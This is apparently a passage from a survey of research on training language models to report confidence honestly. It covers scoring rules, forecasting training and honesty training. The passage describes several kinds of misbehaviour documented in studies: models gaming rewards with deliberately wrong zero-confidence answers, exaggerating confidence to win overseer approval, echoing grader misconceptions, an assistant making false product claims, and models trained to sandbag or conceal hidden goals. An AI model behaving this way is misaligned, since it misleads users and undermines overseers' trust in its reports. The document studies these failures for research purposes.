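Suppose a model thinks a claim has probability p of being true and states the probability q. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared distance between q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The loss is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is:

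p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. A model that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it hedges by reporting 50%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

The squaring is essential. If the loss were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the same model's expected loss would be 0.42 if it reported 70% and only 0.30 if it reported 100%, so exaggerating its confidence would lower its expected loss.

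The logarithmic penalty described earlier is also proper, but it is much harsher on confident mistakes. A model that assigns 99% probability to a false claim loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

If a model chooses both the answer and the confidence, a proper score alone gives it an easy way out. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a reward for being right. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q. Its reward is:

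reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − Brier loss

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². A model that honestly reports its probability p has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected score by also giving its most likely answer. If it assigns a 60% probability to Canberra being Australia's capital and 30% to Sydney, an honest report has an expected score of 0.36 for Canberra and 0.09 for Sydney. Reporting 90% for Canberra would lower its expected score to 0.27.

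The quiz also helps explain why this works. Stating a confidence of q is like agreeing to answer in every quiz whose threshold t is below q. The RLCR reward equals the average score when t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones. Overstating confidence means answering in quizzes with a negative expected score, and understating it means skipping quizzes with a positive one.

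Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score here. The table shows a model's expected reward under four reward functions if it states its confidence honestly.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier only | Right answer minus Brier loss (RLCR) | Right answer minus twice the Brier loss | Right answer minus logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
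| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic loss, an answer that is sure to be wrong can score 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average. An unsure model can therefore score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. According to Tan and colleagues, this is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier loss creates the same problem below 50%.

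Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards make an honest report the best one. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Raising c slightly must increase f and reduce g in the ratio (1 − c) to c. The expected gain and loss then balance exactly when c is the real probability of being right, so reporting that probability earns the most on average. A right answer given with zero confidence must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0. The Brier score alone does not, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

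### What the experiments found

Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

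| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only to be right stated confidences between 90% and 100% for nearly all its answers. It had not been trained to state a confidence, so the unfamiliar format could explain part of its disadvantage. But telling it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers removed the analysis from the RLCR model's answers, its error was still only 0.09, so the reward mattered more than the prompt. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

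The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the average error was still large, at 0.21. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on an artificial task in which the model saw at most five draws and predicted which of five options would come up next. The model soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero. The Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy on the same task. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and reached 59.5% accuracy.

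Tan and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs on ordinary datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, after training with each reward. DeepMath is a set of math problems, and the modified HotpotQA has paragraphs missing.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Full HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
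| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answer minus Brier loss | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Right answer minus twice the Brier loss | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Right answer minus logarithmic loss | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where the model was least likely to be right. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which makes no false claim about confidence but withholds a best guess that might have been useful.

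A sound reward doesn't guarantee good training. One of the rewards that passed both of Tan and colleagues' tests still reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. Rewards that pass can also penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

Developers can also use proper scoring rules when they train on labelled examples instead of rewards. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a version of the Brier score for a model that chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. This loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its real chance of being right.

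### Scoring against the verdict

Everything so far assumes the label is correct. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to a claim being true, but a 90% probability to the grader accepting it. The table gives the expected Brier loss for two reports.

| Stated probability | Scored against the truth | Scored against the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Suppose a model believes there is a 20% chance that a claim is true and a 90% chance that the grader will accept it. Under the Brier score, the model's best report is 20% if developers score it against the truth, but 90% if they score it against the grader's verdict. In the second case, honestly reporting 20% raises the expected penalty by 0.49. The derivation of the Brier score works for any event with two outcomes, so a proper scoring rule elicits the model's probability of whatever event determines the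 label, including a grader's acceptance.

The extra penalty for honesty is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here (0.9 − 0.2)². It is close to zero for most claims and largest for the confident misconceptions that make the problem dangerous.

Adding a confidence score can make the pressure to misreport stronger. Suppose a model is 97% sure the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, but the grader accepts that true answer 10% of the time and the false one 90%. If the reward depends only on acceptance, the true answer earns 0.1 on average and the false one 0.9. Under the RLCR reward, the true answer with an honest 97% confidence earns about −0.75 on average, while the false answer with 90% confidence earns 0.81. A developer who checked that 90% confidence against the same grader's verdicts would find it perfectly calibrated.

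As with simple accept-or-reject rewards, random mistakes are less harmful. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), each check returns a noisy measurement that is right on average, and a proper scoring rule still makes the true value the best report. Yes/no verdicts with random errors are not right on average, but developers can correct for the errors. If a grader reverses 10% of verdicts at random, a claim that is 20% likely to be true has a 26% chance of acceptance. A model trained on these verdicts should report 26%, and a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original 20%: (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.2.

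No such correction works for predictable errors, because two claims that are equally likely to be true can have very different chances of being accepted. A developer who sees a report of 90% can't tell whether it describes a well-supported fact or a popular myth. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that AI graders' verdicts can depend on an answer's position or the wording of the prompt, and these are predictable errors.

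The RLCR experiments avoided most of this difficulty by using questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right if it matched the reference answer exactly, and they kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the checking program could destabilise training. Exact matching still produces predictable errors. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to an event having taken place in New York City, but 30% to the reference answer being "New York". If it answers "New York City", it gets the best expected score by reporting 70% confidence instead of 100%. Tan and colleagues also warn that errors in judging correctness may affect a model's stated confidence.

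Checking a random sample of answers helps here too, as it did with accept-or-reject rewards. Suppose experts check a tenth of the claims, the model can't tell which, and developers score only those. The best report for the claim in the table is then 20% again, because every label that counts is correct. If the developers also score the other nine-tenths against the ordinary grader's verdicts, the best report becomes 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83%. In this idealised case, scoring those claims with unreliable labels is worse than leaving them unscored. For some claims that experts can't check, later events can supply a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

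### When approval earns a separate reward

Even with correct labels, a second reward can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider an AI agent that proposes an action, states its chance of success, and may act only if an overseer approves. For example, a programming agent might have to say how confident it is in a change before making it. The agent's payoff is:

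w_C × calibration score + w_A × probability of approval × value of the task

The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and acting matter. "Approval" here means permission to act, not a judgment that a claim is true. The calibration score still compares the agent's report with what happens.

The result assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success and the overseer does not. It also assumes that the overseer fixes the approval rule in advance and bases approval on the stated confidence. Finally, it assumes that on some tasks, the most valuable action has too low a chance of success for an honest report to win approval.

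Suppose the overseer approves reports of at least 80%, and the agent's real chance is 60%. Reporting 80% adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the agent's expected Brier loss. If w_C is 1, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than 0.04. If approval is worth 0.1, any agent whose real chance is between about 48% and 80% gains by reporting 80%.

If the probability of approval rises smoothly with the report, a small approval reward shifts the best report by approximately:

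(w_A × value of the task) / (2 × w_C) × slope of the approval rule

For instance, if the approval reward grows steadily by 0.2 as stated confidence rises from 0 to 100%, the agent gets the most reward by adding 10 percentage points to its real probability. The same formula applies if developers score a chatbot's confidence against the truth but also reward it for pleasing users who like confident answers.

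The "trilemma" is that an agent can't always choose the most valuable action, always report its real chance of success, and always get approval. It can do any two of these under a fixed threshold, provided a safer action is available for every difficult task. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the threshold is meant to stop some actions. Lovén and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect of adding a reward to a proper scoring rule follows from classical results. Their formulas are more useful because they show how large an approval reward must be before the agent benefits from exaggerating.

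An overseer who knows the size of the incentive to exaggerate can make good decisions without honest reports. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to an agent, and the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 60% chance of success. The overseer can require a reported chance of at least 80%, because agents with a real chance between 60% and 80% will exaggerate to reach it and those below 60% will not. But if approval is worth more than 0.16, some agents below 60% will claim to be certain, and no threshold can separate them from agents above 60%. The calculation also assumes that approval is worth the same on every task.

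Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep reports honest. Developers could bind the agent to honest reporting and give a competent person or system the tasks it shouldn't attempt, but this requires a way to enforce the commitment. Or they could have a separate critic report the confidence instead of the agent, with no reward for the critic when the action is approved. The critic would then have no reason to exaggerate, but it would need as much information about the action as the agent has.

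Their experiment selected among answers from Qwen2.5-7B without training the model. For each of 100 tasks, they calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities of its words, then selected the answer with the highest payoff from up to 32. Selection improved the Brier score when there was no reward for approval, but adding a large reward raised the selected answers' Brier loss by about 41%. On tasks where the model was usually wrong, 65.8% of the selected confidences fell just above a 70% approval threshold, compared with 18.6% without selection. This confirms that the payoff favours exaggerated confidence when such answers are available, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to exaggerate. With a sharp threshold, training that tried only small changes to an honest model's reports might never reach the reward for a large change.

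### Calibration and honesty

A calibrated model can still misreport its beliefs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns every email a 60% probability of being spam. If 60% of the emails are spam, the filter is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which ones to delete.

Suppose the filter can in fact tell the emails apart. Of 1,000 emails, it accurately estimates that 600 are each 90% likely to be spam and 400 are each 15% likely, which makes 540 + 60 = 600 spam emails. If it reports 60% every time, it is calibrated but misreports its estimate for each email. A test of calibration alone would miss this, but the Brier score detects it, because the average loss is 0.24 for the constant report and about 0.11 for the honest ones. Lovén and colleagues give the same warning about common audits of calibration.

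RLCR's results look more modest by this standard. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.03, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.621 × 0.379 ≈ 0.24. The RLCR model's loss was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. Most of that improvement could therefore have come from lowering its confidence overall, and less from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence did vary between questions, separating right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing.

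An honest model can also be badly calibrated, as when it says 90% because it believes it is 90% likely to be right, but is right only 60% of the time. Training with the Brier score will push the reported number towards 60%, because the loss depends on how often the answers are right and not on what the model believes. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) describes the Brier score as smallest in expectation when a model reports its true belief, which is correct if the model calculates the expectation from its own beliefs. Damani and colleagues define p as the actual probability that the answer matches the label. A model could meet that standard by learning that it is right about 60% of the time on a certain kind of question and reporting 60%, while otherwise behaving as if it were more confident.

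A single answer with a confidence also leaves out the model's other likely answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model diagnoses a patient with tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) or bronchitis (30%). On a set of medical cases, sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from asking an ordinary RLCR model three times. However, the first answer was right less often, in 43% of cases instead of 55%.

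Asking a model for more answers reveals more of what it considers likely. But a scoring rule still applies only to the claims the model states, so it does not prevent paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

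## Rewarding reports by outcomes that settle later

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance on Monday that there will be a rail strike on Friday. Developers can wait until Saturday and then give the model its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the strike happened and 0 if it didn't. A grader's opinion about the strike doesn't affect that score, so the model gains nothing by predicting that opinion or by arguing persuasively for a higher probability. This removes the first premise of the argument that training can favour misreporting, which was that the reward depends on a verdict about the answer.

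### Training on questions that have already settled

Waiting for events makes training slow, so developers mostly use past questions and hide later information from the model. For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, they picked a random date while it was still open and looked up news headlines from before that date. The model read the question and headlines, reasoned about them and stated a probability, which the training program scored against the known outcome.

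The program usually collects several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. Suppose four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their losses are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30, so training reinforces the 60% and 80% attempts, even if 20% was the best estimate. The error averages out only over many questions, because training favours lower reports when similar events don't happen. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), scoring against a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that rationalises whatever happened. Turtel's team showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it could remember the result.

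The standard version of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, can undo the effect of the scoring rule. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which report training favours, because each outcome then counts in proportion to its probability divided by the spread of scores when it occurs. If an event has a 20% chance and the attempts cluster around 20%, the scores vary about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Training then pushes the reports towards (0.2/4) / (0.2/4 + 0.8), or about 6%. Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

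### How leaked answers spoil the training

Withholding later information is difficult because a model may have learned the outcome from its original training text, even if that text never mentions the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how anything written between the forecast date and the end of the model's training data can carry information about what happened. Telling the model to ignore such knowledge is not enough, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after the forecast date.

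Search tools also leak information about later events, even when restricted to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. The second was about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which has little to do with that phrase except in light of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

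Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. A question such as "Will the minister resign before the end of the year?" settles early only if the answer is yes. If developers assemble their dataset in June and keep only settled questions, every such question they keep will have the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to questions whose original closing date had already passed.

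A model that finds a leaked answer and reports 99% is reporting honestly, since it has good reason to be sure, but training on such leaks can make it overconfident. If articles reporting that a merger is "complete" are always right in training because they were written after the merger closed, the model learns to treat such articles as proof. When it later sees similar articles that are right only 60% of the time, its expected loss is 0.40 if it reports 100%, compared with 0.24 if it reports 60%.

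The cleanest solution is to ask the model about events that haven't happened yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a system called FutureWorld, in which the model gathers evidence now and receives its reward once the event has happened. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but developers have to wait for them before they can reward the model.

### What the forecasting studies found

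Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier loss of 0.190. The model scored 0.215 before training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices, read as probabilities, scored 0.151. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

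In that study the headlines were fixed in advance, but AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built at Georgia Tech and Amazon, also learns to look for evidence. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events from the following months. The model forecast each event on several dates. Each time, it could search and read a news archive that stopped at that date and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. They scored each forecast against the eventual result.

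The tests of AlphaBet used two sets of questions about events from March to May 2026. One comparison method, BLF, doesn't train the model but has it keep an explicit record of its beliefs while it researches. Another, OpenForecaster, trains the model on passages chosen in advance. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier loss here adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers to a question and ranges from 0 to 2.

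| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier loss | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| With OpenForecaster | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| With BLF | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
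| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought a mid-sized open model roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first set. The trained model remained well behind the crowd of traders, whose prices implied a probability for the eventual outcome about 1.5 times as high (geometric mean). Ye and colleagues also confirmed the problem with dividing by the spread of scores. In a version trained on the logarithmic score, the division raised the Brier loss from 0.687 to 0.779, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

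In a third study, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model that also searched for its own evidence. Its loss on 265 yes/no questions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50% and much worse than the 0.189 from the market's prices. The researchers report that it still finished ahead of every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. The clearer gains were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in how often the model gave a forecast, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

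The precautions against leaks may have made the task harder. In one example, the model had to predict in June 2026 whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected at least two of the pages the model tried to read, and one of the model's searches returned only an article from August 2024.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

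A poor forecast can come from missing evidence or from misusing the evidence at hand. Ye and colleagues separate the two by comparing three forecasts:

- the best possible forecast from everything in the archive by that date
- the best possible forecast from what the model actually found
- the forecast the model gave.

The *information gap* is the model's expected loss from not finding all the evidence, and the *reporting gap* is its expected loss from not giving the best forecast supported by the evidence it found. With a proper scoring rule, the two add up to the model's total avoidable loss.

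Suppose the articles a model has read support a forecast of 60%. In half of such cases the full archive would support 80%, and in the other half 40%. The information gap is then 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 70%, its reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total is 0.05. (These figures count the squared error once, as for a yes/no question.)

Ye and colleagues tested which gap training had narrowed by saving the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and giving them to several models to forecast from. When the same model read both sets, its Brier loss was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with AlphaBet's articles than with the untrained model's. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. Its loss was also 0.035 lower when neither model had any articles, so much of the improvement came from assigning probabilities better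 in general.

The reporting gap compares a model's report with the evidence, not with the model's belief, so it doesn't measure dishonesty. If the evidence supports 60% but the model believes 75%, an honest report of 75% produces a gap. The model could eliminate the gap by reporting 60%, but it would then be misreporting its belief. All three studies found better forecasts, which honest reporting by a well-calibrated model would produce, but none measured belief separately, so they don't show that the models were honest.

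### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Knowing the outcome can also improve people's feedback on ordinary advice. The shop experiment in *Machine Bullshit* suggested that an assistant has an incentive to make false claims when customers rate it before their purchase arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing evaluators what happened next before asking for their rating.

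The researchers used the same kind of simulated shop. A language model played the customer, talked to the assistant and decided what to buy. A simulation then revealed the outcome, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The simulated customer chose between two conversations only after learning the outcome, and these choices became the training signal. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on choices made before the outcome was known.

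They then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. The "real value" in the table is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
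| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have distinguished them. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The other assistant said that none of the products had it.

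The method simulates the consequences because a real company couldn't let thousands of people make bad purchases to get training data. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate as long as its input excludes what the assistant said, because the assistant then can't distort it. But the assistant could still learn to exploit a consistent error in the simulation. If every expensive television had 8K resolution in the simulation, recommending one would earn a good rating whether or not the real television had it. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so hindsight would not have exposed a false claim that no product was suitable.

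### Where outcomes cannot help

No future event will settle most of the questions people ask, such as whether a historical document is genuine or an essay's argument is sound. Other questions will be settled too late to be useful, such as how a nuclear waste store will hold up over 500 years. Some can be settled only if people act in a particular way. For example, a forecast that a drug will fail can't be scored if it persuades the manufacturer not to test the drug.

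Someone or something also has to observe the outcome. Suppose the AI guarding the SmartVault thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond will be gone tomorrow, but a 95% chance that the camera will show it in place. If the score is based on the camera, the AI's best report for "The diamond will be there tomorrow" is 95%, which is also the human simulator's answer. Waiting longer helps if the truth tends to be discovered, since an inspection next year may reveal a fake that fooled the camera, but it doesn't help with a deception that nobody ever discovers.

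Honesty about forecasts also may not carry over to other claims. A model could learn to give careful probabilities when a question has a closing date, but still repeat its graders' misconceptions in conversation. There is some evidence that the benefits of hindsight feedback do carry over. After training on it only in the shop, one of Liang and colleagues' models scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy score barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better. These tests measure whether answers are right, so they can't show whether the model was reporting its beliefs.

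### When the report changes the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast can't affect the event it predicts. But published forecasts often affect the events they predict. Suppose a model publishes the probability q that a concert will sell out, and a higher q makes more people hurry to buy tickets, so the real probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6q.

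The only accurate report is 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the expected Brier loss is

(0.2 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.6q)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q)

and this is largest when q is 0.5.

| Report | Probability that the concert sells out | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The accurate report gets the worst score. A model that maximises its expected score will say the concert is certain to sell out, or certain not to, although it believes neither. It accepts some inaccuracy to get an outcome that is easier to predict.

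Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this is not a quirk of the Brier score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, and under fairly mild assumptions an accurate report is almost never the best one. The problem shrinks as the forecast's influence does. With a linear response like the one above, but a slope α below 0.5 instead of 0.6, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 100% satisfies:

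report − real probability = α × (report − 0.5)

If the slope is 0.1 and the best-scoring report is 90%, the real probability is 86%. When the researchers simulated random situations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The three accurate reports would be 10%, 60% and 90%, but under their formula for the readers' response, the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. The scoring rule rewards the model for causing a run because a nearly certain run is easy to predict.

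### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the incentive. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. With a *counterfactual oracle*, a random process occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it, and an automatic system scores the erased answer once the outcome is known. If people read the answer, the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens.

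The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best report is the probability of the event if nobody sees the forecast. Suppose the concert has a 30% chance of selling out in that case. The oracle reports 30%. When people read that, the chance rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%, so the published answer is 8 percentage points too low, but the oracle had nothing to gain from making it wrong.

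Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

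People sometimes want to know what would happen if no one read the system's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes to prevent them, so a good warning should turn out to be false. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people don't have to throw away real answers.

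The original design has practical drawbacks. If the process erases 1% of answers, developers need about 100 questions for each one they can train on. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate that people would read the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, which brings back the problem of the fooled camera.

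Training on past questions also never rewards a model for influencing outcomes, and it does so without the erasures, because a forecast made today can't change the result of last year's election. But the model learns to predict a world without its own forecasts in it, and its errors could grow as more people rely on it.

### Changing the rule or the way of training

Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for questions with two outcomes, developers can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error of the highest-scoring report as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. However, such a rule penalizes equal mistakes very unevenly. If each percentage point of change in the forecast shifts the event's probability by at most 0.6 points, and the maximum allowed error is 1 point, their rule penalizes the same small mistake about 150 times as heavily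 near 67% as near 50%. A model trained this way might forecast badly around 50%, where mistakes would hardly affect its reward. The researchers proved that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of unevenness, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that avoids rewarding manipulation in a mathematical model that also includes audits.

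Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest keeping the rule but changing how training uses it. Developers could treat the last round's outcomes as fixed and adjust the model's report to match them, rather than letting the model choose a report for its effect on the outcome. If the model first says that the concert has a 90% chance of selling out, such concerts sell out 74% of the time. The next version learns to report 74%, and later versions report 64%, then 59%, and eventually 50%, which is accurate.

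When several reports would be accurate, the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55% leads step by step to 10%, and a first forecast of 65% leads to 90%. Both final reports are honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer the 10% one.

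## Training a model to report its own beliefs

Many questions will never be settled by a future event, so developers can't use outcomes to train a model to answer them honestly. They could instead try a *belief-based target*, which rewards a model when its report matches its belief, whatever a grader thinks of the answer. They would need a measure of belief that the training does not distort.

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and a probe of its activations puts its belief at 3%. Training penalises the difference. The penalty disappears if the model starts to report 3%, as intended. It also disappears if the model comes to believe the claim, or if the probe's reading rises to 90% while the belief stays the same, so the drop in the penalty doesn't show which change occurred.

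Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training models on cases where it is obvious what the model knows, using a lie detector only to help label training answers, and looking for a reward that requires neither a verdict on the answer nor a measure of the model's belief.

### Training on honest admissions

The November 2025 Anthropic study by Wang and colleagues, which compared lie detectors, also tested ways to make models more honest. It used five test settings, each with some evidence that the model's statements don't match its beliefs.

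| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Gives wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm | It answers correctly when the wording is neutral |
| Password | Solves mathematics problems badly without a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | Follows an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies knowing of it | It obeys the instruction |
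| Hidden goal | Exploits supposed biases of reward models, such as a taste for chocolate in recipes, and conceals this | It sometimes reveals the goal when researchers write the start of its reply |
| MASK | Makes false statements under pressure from the prompt | It answers correctly without the pressure |

The researchers had trained the models in the password, secret-instruction and hidden-goal settings to behave this way. The other two settings used ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7.

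For the honesty training, the researchers generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that would lead Claude to deceive people. In one, an assistant for drivers had to play down serious faults. In the training examples, the assistant admitted either to having these instructions, when a user asked about them, or to having given dishonest advice about a grinding brake. The researchers didn't have to measure a belief, because they knew what the assistant had read. They also used no examples from the five test settings, since developers would not have correct labels for the questions on which they most need a model to be honest.

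Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also used a prompt that called for complete honesty. Training on computer code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the models had not simply forgotten how to lie. The best combination brought honesty close to 80% or higher in the harm-pressure, secret-instruction and MASK settings, but the models with a hidden goal remained much less honest. That result is the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows how well a model understands its own goals.

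### A separate channel for honest answers

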